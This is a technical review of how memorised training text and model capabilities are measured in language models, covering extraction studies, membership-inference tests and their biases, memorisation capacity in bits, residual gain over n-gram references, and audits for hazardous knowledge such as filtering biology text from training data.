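In the original study, Carlini and colleagues looked for memorised text in the output of GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI had trained for about 12 passes over 40 gigabytes of web text. They generated three sets of 200,000 samples. The model started without a prompt for the first set, made more random choices at the beginning of each sample for the second, and continued short snippets from the web for the third. The researchers ranked each set in six ways and inspected 100 highly ranked samples from each ranking, or 1,800 in all. OpenAI then checked these against the training data.

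The table shows how many of each 100 samples contained memorised text, for three of the six rankings.

| Ranked by | Started from nothing | More random beginning | Continued web snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Loss compared with zlib size | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Loss compared with that of the smallest GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |

In total they found 604 different memorised samples, including 32 with contact details of people or businesses. One random string of 87 characters came from a single web page, where it occurred ten times.

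Loss alone did badly mainly because the model gives high probabilities to repetitive text. The same thing happens with DNA. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) took the lowest-loss sequence from each of 27 runs. None met the paper's criterion for a match with the training data, and 26 were too simple or repetitive by its thresholds. Dividing the loss by compressed size is meant to remove this kind of false alarm.

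The zlib ranking mostly turned up text that is common on the web, such as news headlines and software licences. It found only one random-looking string, while rankings that used two smaller GPT-2 models found 13 and 10. A smaller language model was also trained on many copies of the common licences, so its loss on them is low and they drop down the list. Zlib compresses a licence no better than other English prose, so licences stay high in its ranking. Random strings are also short compared with a 256-token sample and barely change its total, so an auditor looking for passwords or keys should score short stretches separately.

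### Was this passage in the training data?

Researchers soon applied the same ratio to the harder problem of membership testing, which is deciding whether a model trained on a given passage. Auditors use membership tests to look for private or copyrighted text and leaked test questions. The candidates in the GPT-2 study were the most extreme of 200,000 samples, but a membership test has to work on ordinary passages, most of which appear in the training data only once or a few times.

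The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the test rates a randomly chosen member as more likely to be training text than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five tests on Pythia models, with members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set. On the largest model, with 12 billion weights, the zlib test had an AUC of 0.515, hardly better than 0.513 for loss alone. Subtracting the loss of another language model, with three billion weights, gave 0.558. Duan and colleagues picked that reference model after trying several, most of which did poorly, so 0.558 may slightly overstate how well this method works. Code from GitHub was the exception, with an AUC of 0.690 for zlib and 0.559 for the reference model.

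*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a cleaner split between members and non-members. Pythia's developers shuffled the training text and saved the model at intervals, so the text a model had read by step 97,000 differs only by chance from the text it was about to read. On five models with up to 2.8 billion weights, zlib's AUC was 0.499 or 0.500. With the threshold set to flag 1% of non-members, the test flagged 1.6% of members. At those rates, an audit of 1,000 passages, half of them members, would flag about eight members and five non-members. The small advantage could be luck, since the test flagged 16 passages in a sample of 1,000 members and guessing would flag ten.

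Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *OLMo-Detect*. They ran 15 tests that need no labelled examples on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, and the zlib test came first with an average AUC of 0.68. Its AUC varied widely, however. It was 0.59 on text from the main stage of training. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems that the developers added later in training, it was 0.89 for the model with 7 billion weights and 0.99 for the largest. Repetition doesn't fully explain this difference, because the GSM8K problems occurred six times each in the training data, while the sampled web pages occurred nine times and were much harder to detect.

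Results on ordinary text are weak even with stronger reference models than zlib. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used 128 reference models for each model they tested. Each reference model was trained on a random half of the texts, so for any passage they could compare the tested model's loss with the losses of models that had trained on it and models that had not. When the tested models trained for a single pass over a typical amount of text, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest, with a billion weights, it was 0.553. For a model with 44 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when it trained for two passes over half as much text.

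Pooling many passages is more promising than judging one, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, an AUC of 0.524 (zlib's figure on Wikipedia in Duan and colleagues' test) means that the group averages are 0.085 standard deviations apart. With 2,500 independent passages in each group, that difference would be three standard errors. If the groups differed only in membership, an auditor could then say that the model had probably trained on the collection, though not which passages it had trained on.

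### Tests that detect the wrong difference

That assumption often fails. One popular benchmark, WikiMIA, takes its members from Wikipedia pages written before 2017 and its non-members from pages written after the start of 2023. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built a classifier that uses only which words a passage contains and never runs the language model. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it identified 94.7% of the members, while the best published test identified 43.2%. Searching the text for dates identified 52.3%.

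Das and colleagues beat the published tests in this way on all eight benchmarks they examined. Even a gap of one month left detectable differences. Research preprints from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or the name of one conference's template.

Duan and colleagues measured the effect by changing the non-members while keeping the model and the source of members the same. These are their AUCs for Wikipedia text and the largest Pythia model.

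| Non-members | Loss alone | zlib | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the Pile's own test set | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.579 |
| The same, but with little overlap with the training data | 0.666 | 0.631 | 0.677 |
| Articles from August 2023 or later | 0.680 | 0.607 | 0.796 |

The middle row includes only passages that share at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data. This filter removes near copies of members, but it also selects unusually original passages, which would have a higher loss regardless of what the model had memorised.

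Removing duplicates can cause a similar bias. Suppose there are two copies of a rare document. If both are in the training set, the developers delete one. If both are in the test set and the developers compare that set only with the training set, they keep both. The two sets then differ for a reason unrelated to the model.

Shi and colleagues also filtered their non-members for overlap, but they matched the members to the non-members in word frequencies and, where possible, in date and quality. A classifier based on word counts could not tell the groups apart, but it would miss differences in longer phrases, so part of the 0.59 on ordinary training text may still come from the filter. A mismatch between the groups can hide memorisation as well as give a false sign of it. When Shi and colleagues dropped the matching, zlib's AUC on mathematical web pages fell by 0.31, while the AUC for loss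 alone rose by 0.29.

Before trusting a membership result, an auditor should run a word-count classifier on the same two groups of texts. If the classifier does better than chance, the groups need to be better matched.

### Memorisation measured in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, replace the yes-or-no question with an amount. They count the bits a model saves on a passage beyond what a reference model saves by knowing the general pattern. In practice, they estimate

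memorised bits = log₂ max(m(x), r(x)) − log₂ r(x)

where m(x) and r(x) are the probabilities that the audited model and the reference give to the passage x. This is the residual gain on the passage if the audited model does better, and zero otherwise.

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) uses an artificial language whose sentences have six words from a vocabulary of 60. A model that assigns every word equal probability needs 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits per sentence. The grammar allows two word orders and ten words in each position, which makes two million sentences, so a model that has learned the grammar perfectly needs log₂ 2,000,000 = 20.93 bits. If a model's loss on a training sentence is only 5 bits, the grammar accounts for 14.51 bits of the reduction and memorisation for the other 15.93.

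Nobody knows the exact grammar of real text, so Morris and colleagues used another language model, trained on a larger collection, as the reference. Small models memorised more as their training sets grew, up to a limit. With still more text, memorisation fell and the models began to predict new text better. Once the training set was large enough, the models completed training passages word for word no more often than passages outside the training set.

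The zlib test makes the same kind of comparison with a much weaker reference. On the 2,048-byte pieces of Wikipedia that Delétang and colleagues compressed, the largest Chinchilla model's residual gain over gzip was about 6,500 bits per piece. Most of that gain probably comes from knowledge of English and the world. Zlib can therefore help rank passages, but a model's residual gain over zlib does not measure how much of a passage the model has memorised.

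The stronger reference also has drawbacks. It is a neural network, so it is not transparent, and in the text experiments its training data included the passages under test. If the reference had also memorised a passage, the formula would give too low a figure, possibly zero.

### How much a model can hold

Random data avoids the problem of choosing a reference, because it has no general pattern to learn. Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a loss below 704 bits for a whole sequence is evidence of memorisation. As they added sequences, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off, at about 25 million bits for a model with 6.86 million weights. That is enough to store some 36,000 sequences.

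Doubling the storage for each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average limit across the models only slightly, from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

Other experiments give lower figures. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who measured 2 bits per parameter when a model was trained on each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when it was trained on each fact 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used Morris and colleagues' method with random labels and measured about 0.8 bits per parameter.

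Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, estimated 0.5 to 1 bit for random binary sequences. They counted a sequence as 100 memorised bits if the model predicted at least 90% of it correctly, and as zero otherwise. Morris and colleagues counted partial savings and trained for far longer, so the estimates don't necessarily conflict. Each estimate measures what a particular training run stored, which is a lower bound on what the network could hold.

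Even at the highest figure, 3.6 bits per parameter, a model has little room to store each passage. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it could store about 0.002 bits per token if it stored nothing else. This is consistent with the poor record of membership tests. A formula that Morris and colleagues fitted to their results also predicts that a test based on loss will do no better than chance on the average passage in such a model. The formula is approximate, since it predicted a score of 0.75 for two larger models and they measured 0.71 and 0.66.

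But models spread their capacity unevenly across texts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that most of the 14 models it tested had not memorised most of 200 books, but that Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights produced a near-perfect copy of a *Harry Potter* novel. A model may also memorise a text that appears only once in its training. After training on other random sequences, the largest one-layer model of Nguyen, Norman and Reddy memorised some new ones after a single presentation.

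### When the match in the corpus is the finding

An auditor checking for memorisation should not dismiss a passage just because the language model barely outperforms an n-gram model on it. Suppose a private letter of 300 tokens is in the training data, and the auditor uses a smoothed ∞-gram model built from the same data as the reference. The reference can copy the letter from its corpus, so its loss is 40 bits. The language model's loss is 30 bits, which leaves a residual gain of only 10 bits. An auditor looking for unexplained abilities would therefore set the letter aside, but it may be the most important passage in the test for a privacy auditor.

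If removing the letter from the reference's corpus raises the reference's loss to 2,500 bits, the residual gain becomes 2,470 bits. The auditor should report the gain both with and without the letter in the corpus. The first figure shows that copying from the corpus would be enough to predict the letter, and the second shows how much better the language model predicts it than general statistics do. Some of the 2,470 bits will still come from ordinary knowledge of English, so the auditor should compare this figure with the gain on similar letters that the model cannot have read.

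The corpus also shows how widely a passage had spread. Carlini and colleagues treat a memorised string as more serious the fewer documents contain it. Repetition also matters, even within one document. GPT-2 could reproduce every web address they tested that occurred at least 33 times in a single page, and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. An auditor should therefore record both how many documents contain a passage and how many times it occurs in total.

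Privacy and copyright audits need different references. A phone number listed on thousands of pages is hardly private, but a famous novel remains under copyright however often people quote it. If the reference's corpus includes all those quotations, the novel will look like general knowledge. For a copyright audit, the auditor should therefore remove the quotations from the corpus along with the book.

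Short matches are weak evidence in either case. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum for claiming that a model has reproduced training text as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. It criticises a study that reported models reproducing up to 90% of a book. That study counted any match of five words, pooled 100 attempts per excerpt, and gave the model a plot summary that could supply much of the wording. In 24 of its 243 results, the study reported 20% to 51% of a book as memorised although no single attempt matched more than 20 words in a row from the excerpt.

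A long match does not by itself show memorisation, since a model can count from 1 to 100 without having memorised any particular page. Measuring the passage in bits under a reference model without access to the source accounts for such cases, because predictable text takes few bits. To check for chance matches, Cooper runs the same procedure on books published after the model's training data ends, where any apparent memorisation is a false alarm.

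He also separates memorisation from extraction (getting the model to output the text) and from the legal question of whether the output could replace the original. A low loss is evidence only of memorisation. In some of Morris and colleagues' experiments, a membership test was almost always right even though the models never completed a training passage word for word.

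## Whether the residual gain shows where capabilities lie

A large residual gain shows that the language model predicted a token much better than the counts did. We need separate support to claim that such tokens are also where the model uses its capabilities. The best argument for this claim comes from people who expected, before it was obvious, that training on text prediction alone would produce capable models.

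### The last-bits argument

A network in training first learns the patterns that save the most bits, such as letter frequencies, spelling and common phrases, and then learns grammar. After that, the argument goes, it can lower its loss only by knowing facts, keeping track of who and what a text is about, and drawing inferences. The savings from these abilities look tiny on average because few tokens depend on them.

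Suppose that once every 500 characters a novel contains a *he* or *she* that a model can predict only by tracking who is speaking. Compared with guessing, tracking the speaker lowers the loss by almost one bit per pronoun, or about 0.002 bits per character. Going from letter pairs to letter triples lowered Shannon's entropy estimate for English by about 0.2 bits per character, a hundred times as much, and requires no understanding of the story. Subtracting an n-gram model's loss removes most of the easy gains, so the hard ones should make up a much larger share of what remains.

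Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who funds a prize for compressing text from Wikipedia, holds that compressing well is closely related to acting intelligently. Mahoney justified his Wikipedia benchmark by imagining a program that assigns every possible conversation the probability that people would have it. Such a program could answer questions by drawing replies from those probabilities, and nobody could tell its answers from a person's.

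These arguments are about a perfect predictor. They give good reason to think that a model needs facts and inference to reach the lowest possible loss, but they don't show that any particular reduction in loss along the way comes from inference, since a model can also lower its loss by learning the names of more villages.

### Rarer bits or deeper bits

*Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) argues that loss falls steadily as networks grow because natural text contains patterns of every frequency, and larger networks learn increasingly rare ones. If so, the later bits of improvement may come from patterns that are rarer than the earlier ones but no deeper.

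Michaud and colleagues turned a similar idea into a formula. They assume that a network learns separate skills, which they call quanta, and that it needs a fixed number of examples, τ, to learn each one. If a fraction p of the training examples call for a skill, the network learns it once

D × p ≥ τ

where D is the number of training examples. With a τ of 1,000, a network would need ten billion examples to learn a skill that one example in ten million calls for. The formula contains nothing about difficulty. A network would learn a rule of chemistry and the name of a minor football ground at the same time if equally many examples depended on each. This is a simplification, because some skills surely take more examples than others.

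Later savings may also come from using longer contexts. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes theoretical work on artificial grammars in which more training data lets a model use text from further back. In some of these grammars, correlations between short strings and later tokens are enough to recover the complete hidden structure. A model might therefore be able to learn sentence structure from statistics similar to those in an n-gram table, even though sentence structure ranks above mere statistics in the last-bits argument. The supporting experiments used small character-level models with very short contexts.

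A rare fact and a difficult inference can have the same residual gain. Building the reference from a larger corpus helps separate them, because the corpus will contain more of the rare names. It helps less with facts that are worded differently in the test text than in the corpus.

### Task scores during training

If the claim is right, a network's task scores should rise as its predictions move away from simple statistics. Michaelov and colleagues saw signs of this in the Pythia models, where their formula fit less well as benchmark scores rose, with the largest drop in the largest networks. The benchmarks included SciQ, a set of science questions, and LAMBADA, where a model supplies the last word of a passage. They suggest that the predictions had begun to reflect more complex cues.

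They based this on comparing graphs and did not test the relationship statistically. The fall in fit also mostly reflected the weakening influence of word frequency, while 5-gram probabilities influenced the larger models more than the smaller ones. The best-scoring models therefore depended less on word frequencies, but not clearly less on longer n-grams.

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used a longer-range reference, an ∞-gram model of the Pile. They followed five Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion weights through training on the same data. At each stage, they compared the probabilities that the Pythia models and the ∞-gram model gave to the correct answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA. The rank correlation between the two sets of probabilities rose, peaked, and then levelled off or fell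 slightly. Most of the improvement in the Pythia models' TriviaQA accuracy came after the peak. Their accuracy on SciQ improved throughout.

This fits the claim better, because the improvement came after agreement with the counts had stopped growing. But the ∞-gram model was a fairly weak reference on these questions. It matched five tokens or fewer 89% of the time, so it could rarely connect a clue at the start of a question with the answer. Li and colleagues also describe their findings as primarily correlational. Many things change during training, and any of them could have raised the scores.

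### Counting phrases that belong to a task

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, built a reference that can make that connection. Their task-gram model counts pairs of phrases, one from a question and one from its answer, that occur anywhere in the same document:

P(answer phrase | question phrase) = (documents containing both) / (occurrences of the question phrase)

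If the phrase "capital of Peru" occurs 2,000 times in the corpus and 500 documents contain both that phrase and *Lima*, the task-gram model gives *Lima* a probability of 0.25, however far apart the two are. Anyone can look up these counts, although a neural network helped choose which pairs to count by measuring how similar their phrases were in meaning.

Wang and colleagues compared these probabilities with the ones that Pythia models of up to 12 billion weights gave to the same answer phrases. The counts came from the models' own training data. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means that the two sets of probabilities rank all the phrases in the same order.

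| Task | Correlation with the task-gram model | Change in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | above 0.35 | closer to the counts |
| Exam questions needing knowledge (MMLU) | above 0.25 | further from the counts |
| Exam questions needing reasoning (MMLU) | generally lower | further from the counts |
| Translation (WMT) | not significant | more phrase pairs that are absent from the corpus |
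| School mathematics (GSM8K) | not significant | further from the counts |

Factual recall was thus closest to the statistics of the training text, which fits the claim. The difference between knowledge and reasoning was clearest with three-token phrases and nearly disappeared with five-token phrases.

The evidence for the bottom rows is weaker than it looks. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so that result comes from models that mostly could not do the task. The other tasks also had fewer matching phrase pairs in the corpus than TriviaQA. Counts are noisy when matches are few, and this noise lowers the correlation even if the network relies on the same statistics.

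Wang and colleagues measured rank correlation, not loss, so their results can't be converted into bits of residual gain. Even the best correlation, 0.35, is modest, since it means that one ranking accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other.

They also tried to influence the behaviour directly by having GPT-4o rewrite each task's instructions to contain phrases that were either common or rare in the training data. The largest Pythia model answered 28.7% of the trivia questions correctly with common phrases and 23.2% with rare ones. On GSM8K, rare phrases did slightly better. The largest difference was 7.9% against 6.3%, or about 20 problems, for an OLMo model trained to follow instructions. A different pair of rewritten instructions might well have reversed that difference.

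The most useful result for an auditor may be how much the choice of reference mattered. On TriviaQA, the ∞-gram model's correlation with the networks stayed below 0.25 and fell as they grew, while the task-gram model's rose. Larger networks matched counts of adjacent tokens less closely and counts of facts that occur together more closely. An ordinary n-gram reference would therefore leave much factual knowledge in the residual gain, but a reference that counts distant pairs could account for some of it.

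In models with more than 410 million weights, scores on all four tasks generally rose with the number of relevant phrase pairs in the corpus, even on tasks where the models' outputs did not follow those counts. A model may need many examples of translated phrases to learn to translate, even if it then writes translations that do not appear in its training data.

### Loss on selected tokens

If capabilities show up on particular tokens, the loss on those tokens should predict task scores better than the average loss does. The best evidence comes from work on long documents. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), models with a lower average loss on short texts consistently do better on short-text tasks, but several groups found no such relationship for long texts.

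Fang and colleagues proposed a measure called LongPPL to fix this. It compares the predictions a model makes given a long context with those it makes given a short one to find the tokens that depend on distant text, then calculates perplexity on those tokens alone. According to the survey, LongPPL correlates strongly with scores on long-document tasks.

LongPPL resembles an audit whose reference model is the language model itself with most of its context removed. That reference already captures grammar and many facts, so the residual gain comes mostly from the use of distant text. The token selection is also tailored to the tasks whose scores it is meant to predict, since both the selected tokens and the tasks need long contexts.

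The same way of selecting tokens can fail on other tasks. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) used Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, to compare measures for judging styles of step-by-step reasoning. Ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82, while two versions of LongPPL had 0.60 and 0.62. Because the reasoning was short, LongPPL's rule of favouring tokens that depend on distant text discarded useful ones.

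None of these studies chose tokens by their residual gain over an n-gram model, but the experiment would be simple. A researcher would use one language model to find the high-gain tokens in a set of documents, then measure the loss of 20 or 30 other models on those tokens and on the full text. If the claim is right, the loss on the high-gain tokens should correlate better with task scores than the loss on the full text does. The comparison should exclude the model that selected the tokens, because the selection favours tokens on which that model happened to do well.

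### A model trained without its unexplained part

A more direct test would remove whatever the reference fails to explain and measure what the model can no longer do. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on a model built from concepts. Just before each prediction, the model's internal numbers are the sum of three parts. One comes from a library of more than 33,000 named concepts, another comes from unnamed concepts the model forms during training, and the third is a remainder that neither set explains.

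Madsen and colleagues trained two small models with about 1.5 billion weights each, one with the remainder and one without it. They tested both on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible of four endings for a description of an everyday event. The model trained with the remainder had an accuracy of about 0.36, and the one trained without it about 0.31. Guessing gives 0.25, so leaving out the remainder removed nearly half of the advantage over guessing.

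This is only an analogy for the audit, because the remainder is what the concepts leave unexplained, not what n-grams leave unexplained, so it could contain simple phrase statistics. The model without the remainder also had a higher loss from the start of training, and any other model with that loss might have scored just as low on HellaSwag. Because Madsen and colleagues trained it without the remainder from the beginning, the result doesn't show what a finished model would lose if someone removed the remainder.

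### Giving a network the counts

The opposite experiment improves a network's n-gram knowledge and measures the effect on its loss and task scores. If this knowledge had nothing to do with capabilities, loss would fall and task scores would stay the same. If task scores depended only on average loss, they would improve by an amount equivalent to the drop in loss.

Magnusson and colleagues got a result between the two when they added n-gram counts to the input of networks with 60 million to 1 billion weights. As noted above, the counts improved predictions of ordinary text by the same amount as 46% to 89% more training computation. For what they call task loss, the bits per byte needed to encode the correct answers to benchmark questions, the gain was equivalent to only 6% to 56% more computation. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions also improved at almost every training budget.

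N-gram knowledge therefore helped less on the tasks than on ordinary text, but it still helped. This supports a weaker version of the claim, that the bits that n-gram counts explain matter less for capabilities than the average bit.

However, a model can lower its task loss by learning how answers are usually worded. Task loss is also an equally weighted average over 74 test configurations, 17 of which are translations of one set of programming problems into other programming languages. Magnusson and colleagues report the gains only as overall averages, so counts might have helped a lot with trivia and hardly at all with mathematics.

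In another experiment, they took trained networks with a billion parameters and mixed counts from specialist text into the table, without changing any parameters. With a quarter of the weight on the specialist counts, task loss fell in mathematics, medicine and law, and average accuracy rose in mathematics and law. The mathematics counts can't have solved the problems, because they only record what tends to follow sequences of up to five or six tokens. They could have helped predict the notation and the usual form of an answer, while the network solved the problems. Part of a model's score on a mathematics test may therefore come from predictions that an auditor would attribute to the counts.

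### Learned n-gram lookup

In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) found larger effects in a larger model. They added a component called Engram, which uses the last few tokens to look up entries in a very large table. Each entry is a list of numbers learned during training. A gate reduces the effect of any entry that doesn't fit the wider context.

They compared two models that each had 27 billion weights and used the same amount of computation, one with Engram and one without. The model without Engram was a mixture of experts, which contains many small subnetworks and runs only a few of them for each token. The Engram model had fewer subnetworks, to make room for the table.

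| Type of task | Gain with Engram (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU 3.4, CMMLU 4.0, MMLU-Pro 1.8 |
| Reasoning and reading | BBH 5.0, ARC-Challenge 3.7, DROP 3.3 |
| Code and mathematics | HumanEval 3.0, MATH 2.4, GSM8K 2.2 |
| Finding and tracking items in long texts | Multi-Query NIAH 12.8, Variable Tracking 12.0 |

The average gain from the lookup table was 4.0 points on the reasoning and reading tests and 3.1 on the knowledge tests, although one would expect a lookup table to help most with knowledge. Cheng and colleagues also describe the gains in code and mathematics as larger than those in knowledge, but their figures for code and mathematics average only 2.5 points.

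They attribute the gains in reasoning to the table taking over work from the network's early layers. An ordinary network uses several of these layers to recognise a common name or phrase made of several tokens. When a table does this instead, the layers can do other work, and attention can concentrate on distant text. Their analyses of the network's layers support this explanation.

Cheng and colleagues also found that "memory cannot replace computation". In models with 9.9 billion weights, they varied the table's share of the weights that are idle on any given token. A share of about 20% worked best, lowering the loss by 0.02 bits per token. With about 60%, the model did no better than one without a table.

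An auditor can separate n-gram knowledge from reasoning in the score by subtracting an n-gram model's loss. But if this explanation is right, the two compete for the same layers inside the network, and a model may reason better because something else handles its n-grams. The residual gain would not show this directly, because it compares predictions, not the computation that produces them.

Engram's table holds learned numbers, not counts, so its entries may record more than what usually comes next. An outside test also found a smaller benefit. In *Lngram*, Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 2 billion weights, and Engram raised the average score on five benchmarks by about 0.8 points. Their own version, which looks up patterns in the network's internal numbers instead of its tokens, raised it by 1.4 points, mostly on tests of knowledge and everyday physical sense.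 The gain on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to, was not statistically significant.

None of the five benchmarks mainly tests mathematics or code, and the models were much smaller, so these results don't contradict Cheng and colleagues. But the evidence for large gains in reasoning still comes mainly from the developers of Engram.

### Style and topic

Much of the residual gain may come from style and topic rather than any capability. A language model that recognises a court judgment will predict the text slightly better throughout, because it assigns higher probability to legal words and British spelling. Suppose this saves half a bit on each of 1,000 tokens, while the three tokens that depend on following the legal argument save eight bits each. Style and topic then account for 500 bits and the argument for 24.

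Work on long contexts suggests that such diffuse savings are common. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) repeatedly doubled the context of three language models, from 2,000 tokens up to 64,000. Almost every doubling reduced the loss on more than 40% of tokens, and in every case more tokens improved than got worse. A few tokens that need a distant fact could not produce this pattern. The count includes very small changes, though, so it doesn't show how much of the total saving was diffuse.

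An auditor can reduce the problem by building the reference from text of the same kind, since a five-gram model trained on court judgments would also expect legal words. Magnusson and colleagues built their specialist law table from 12 billion tokens, about 0.2% the size of the collection behind their general table. The tests for sorting leftover tokens can then deal with some of what remains. Neither step removes style completely, so the total residual gain on a document is a poor measure of how much skill it took to predict.

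### Decisive tokens with small gains

The residual gain may also be small on a token that decides whether a model succeeds at a task. A language model's loss is never below zero, so the gain on a token can't exceed the reference's loss on it. Suppose a long proof ends with the question of whether a statement is true, and the reference gives *yes* and *no* a probability of one half each. A model that has followed the whole proof can gain at most one bit on the answer, while a model that remembers an unusual surname might gain twelve bits on the name.

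Ranking tokens by residual gain would therefore put the surname far above the proof, and a threshold of two bits would exclude every such yes-or-no answer. Longer answers have the same problem if one wrong sign or digit makes the whole answer wrong.

An auditor who knows the position of the decisive token can deal with this by dividing the gain by the reference's loss, which gives the share of the uncertainty that the language model removed. If the reference's loss on *yes* is one bit and the language model gives *yes* a probability of 0.97, it has removed 96% of the uncertainty. If it lowers the loss on the surname from twelve bits to six, it has removed half. This works only at chosen positions, because across a whole text trivial words would often have the highest shares. The auditor should also ask several questions with known answers, including some where the answer is *no*, since one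 confident *yes* could be due to luck or a tendency to answer *yes*.

This reply requires the auditor to know beforehand what the capability is and where it would appear. The residual gain then helps to measure a suspected capability but did not reveal it.

### Equal loss and unequal skill

Two models with the same average loss have the same average residual gain over any reference, but they can differ greatly in what they can do. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) compared models built for long documents with Llama 2, which can only use 4,096 tokens of context, and found similar perplexity on long texts. Nearby text is enough to predict most tokens, so the ability to use distant text hardly affects the average.

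*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a model can make a confident mistake on an input while its average loss on that input is arbitrarily close to zero. For example, a mistake that adds 20 bits to the total loss on a 100,000-token text raises the average by only 0.0002 bits per token. Less confident models also tend to get better averages, because the penalty for a wrong prediction grows with the model's confidence.

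The audit doesn't have to use averages. An auditor who keeps the gain on every token could find the mistake, or see that one model improves on tokens that need distant text and another doesn't. But this can only reveal differences that appear in the test documents. If the documents never require the skill, two models could have nearly identical gains on every token and still differ on the task.

Loss can even improve while skill gets worse. Magnusson and colleagues tried two ways of feeding their counts into a network with a billion weights. Both lowered the loss on ordinary text compared with a standard network. One also improved task results, while the other made both task loss and accuracy worse. An auditor who looked only at average residual gain would have rated both networks above the standard one.

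## Testing for capabilities of safety interest

A safety auditor might look for hazardous knowledge, behaviour planted in the model, or deception. The evidence is indirect because no study appears to have tested for any of these by building a classical reference, measuring a model's residual gain over it, and checking whether the tokens with the largest gains reveal the capability.

Michaelov and colleagues came close to the first half when they compared models' probabilities with n-gram scores counted in the models' own training data. But these scores use stupid backoff and are not normalised, so subtracting the losses would not give a valid residual gain. They also tested the models only on ordinary benchmarks.

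### How small one skill is in the average

A hazardous skill that lowers a model's loss by 5 bits on one token in 100,000 would add 0.00005 bits per token to the residual gain. If the average residual gain is 1.5 bits per token, the skill accounts for about 0.003% of it.

No realistic test could detect the skill's effect in an average. If per-document averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, the auditor would need about 400 million documents for the effect to be twice the standard error. Comparing two similar models on the same text would cancel much of the variation, but even a standard deviation a hundred times smaller would require 40,000 documents. Changing only the order of the training data would also probably shift the average by more than the skill's effect of 0.00005 bits.

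Ranking tokens by gain helps, because a gain of 5 bits on one token is easy to see. But suppose 1% of tokens have gains that large, mostly because of names and copied phrases. A test of 100,000 tokens then contains 1,000 such tokens, and only one comes from the skill. If the sorting tests remove 90% of the others, the auditor still has to recognise the right token among about 100.

Alternatively, the auditor can choose text in which the skill matters often. If the skill affects one token in 50, it adds 0.1 bits per token, or 7% of the same average gain, and 100 documents are enough to detect it. But to choose that text, the auditor must already suspect the capability, and could then test for it directly.

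### Removing hazardous text from the training data

Some researchers have trained models without certain documents to see which abilities disappear. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about potentially dangerous biology. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist keywords, which cut the main collection by about 8%.

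The models were tested on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions with four options each, used as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all four options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 25 |
| WMDP-Bio, each option scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 25 |
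| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | varies |

Filtering removed 42% of the model's advantage over guessing in one format and all of it in the other. The general average fell by half a percentage point, which may be noise, since general averages ranged from 55.5% to 57.9% across the four filters O'Brien and colleagues tried. A model can therefore lose much of its hazardous knowledge while its general scores hardly change. These results are test scores, not losses, but they agree with the calculation above.

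The test format closest to an audit has the model score each option separately. The model's answer is the option with the lowest perplexity, adjusted for length, so the test measures loss on text chosen for the purpose.

Simple rules can also account for part of a hazard score. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option got 46% of the original WMDP-Bio questions right. For the first row of the table, they therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. A crude predictor serves here as a reference model for the task, showing how much of the score needs no biology.

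The keyword filter is also a human-readable rule, and it found much of the relevant text without any measurement of residual gain. But a language model had extracted the keywords from papers that experts had already collected, so here too someone had to name the capability first.

The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so their low scores reflect what they remembered, not what they could do with a search engine. An auditor working with documents can make the same distinction using the test for facts described earlier, which removes the preceding text.

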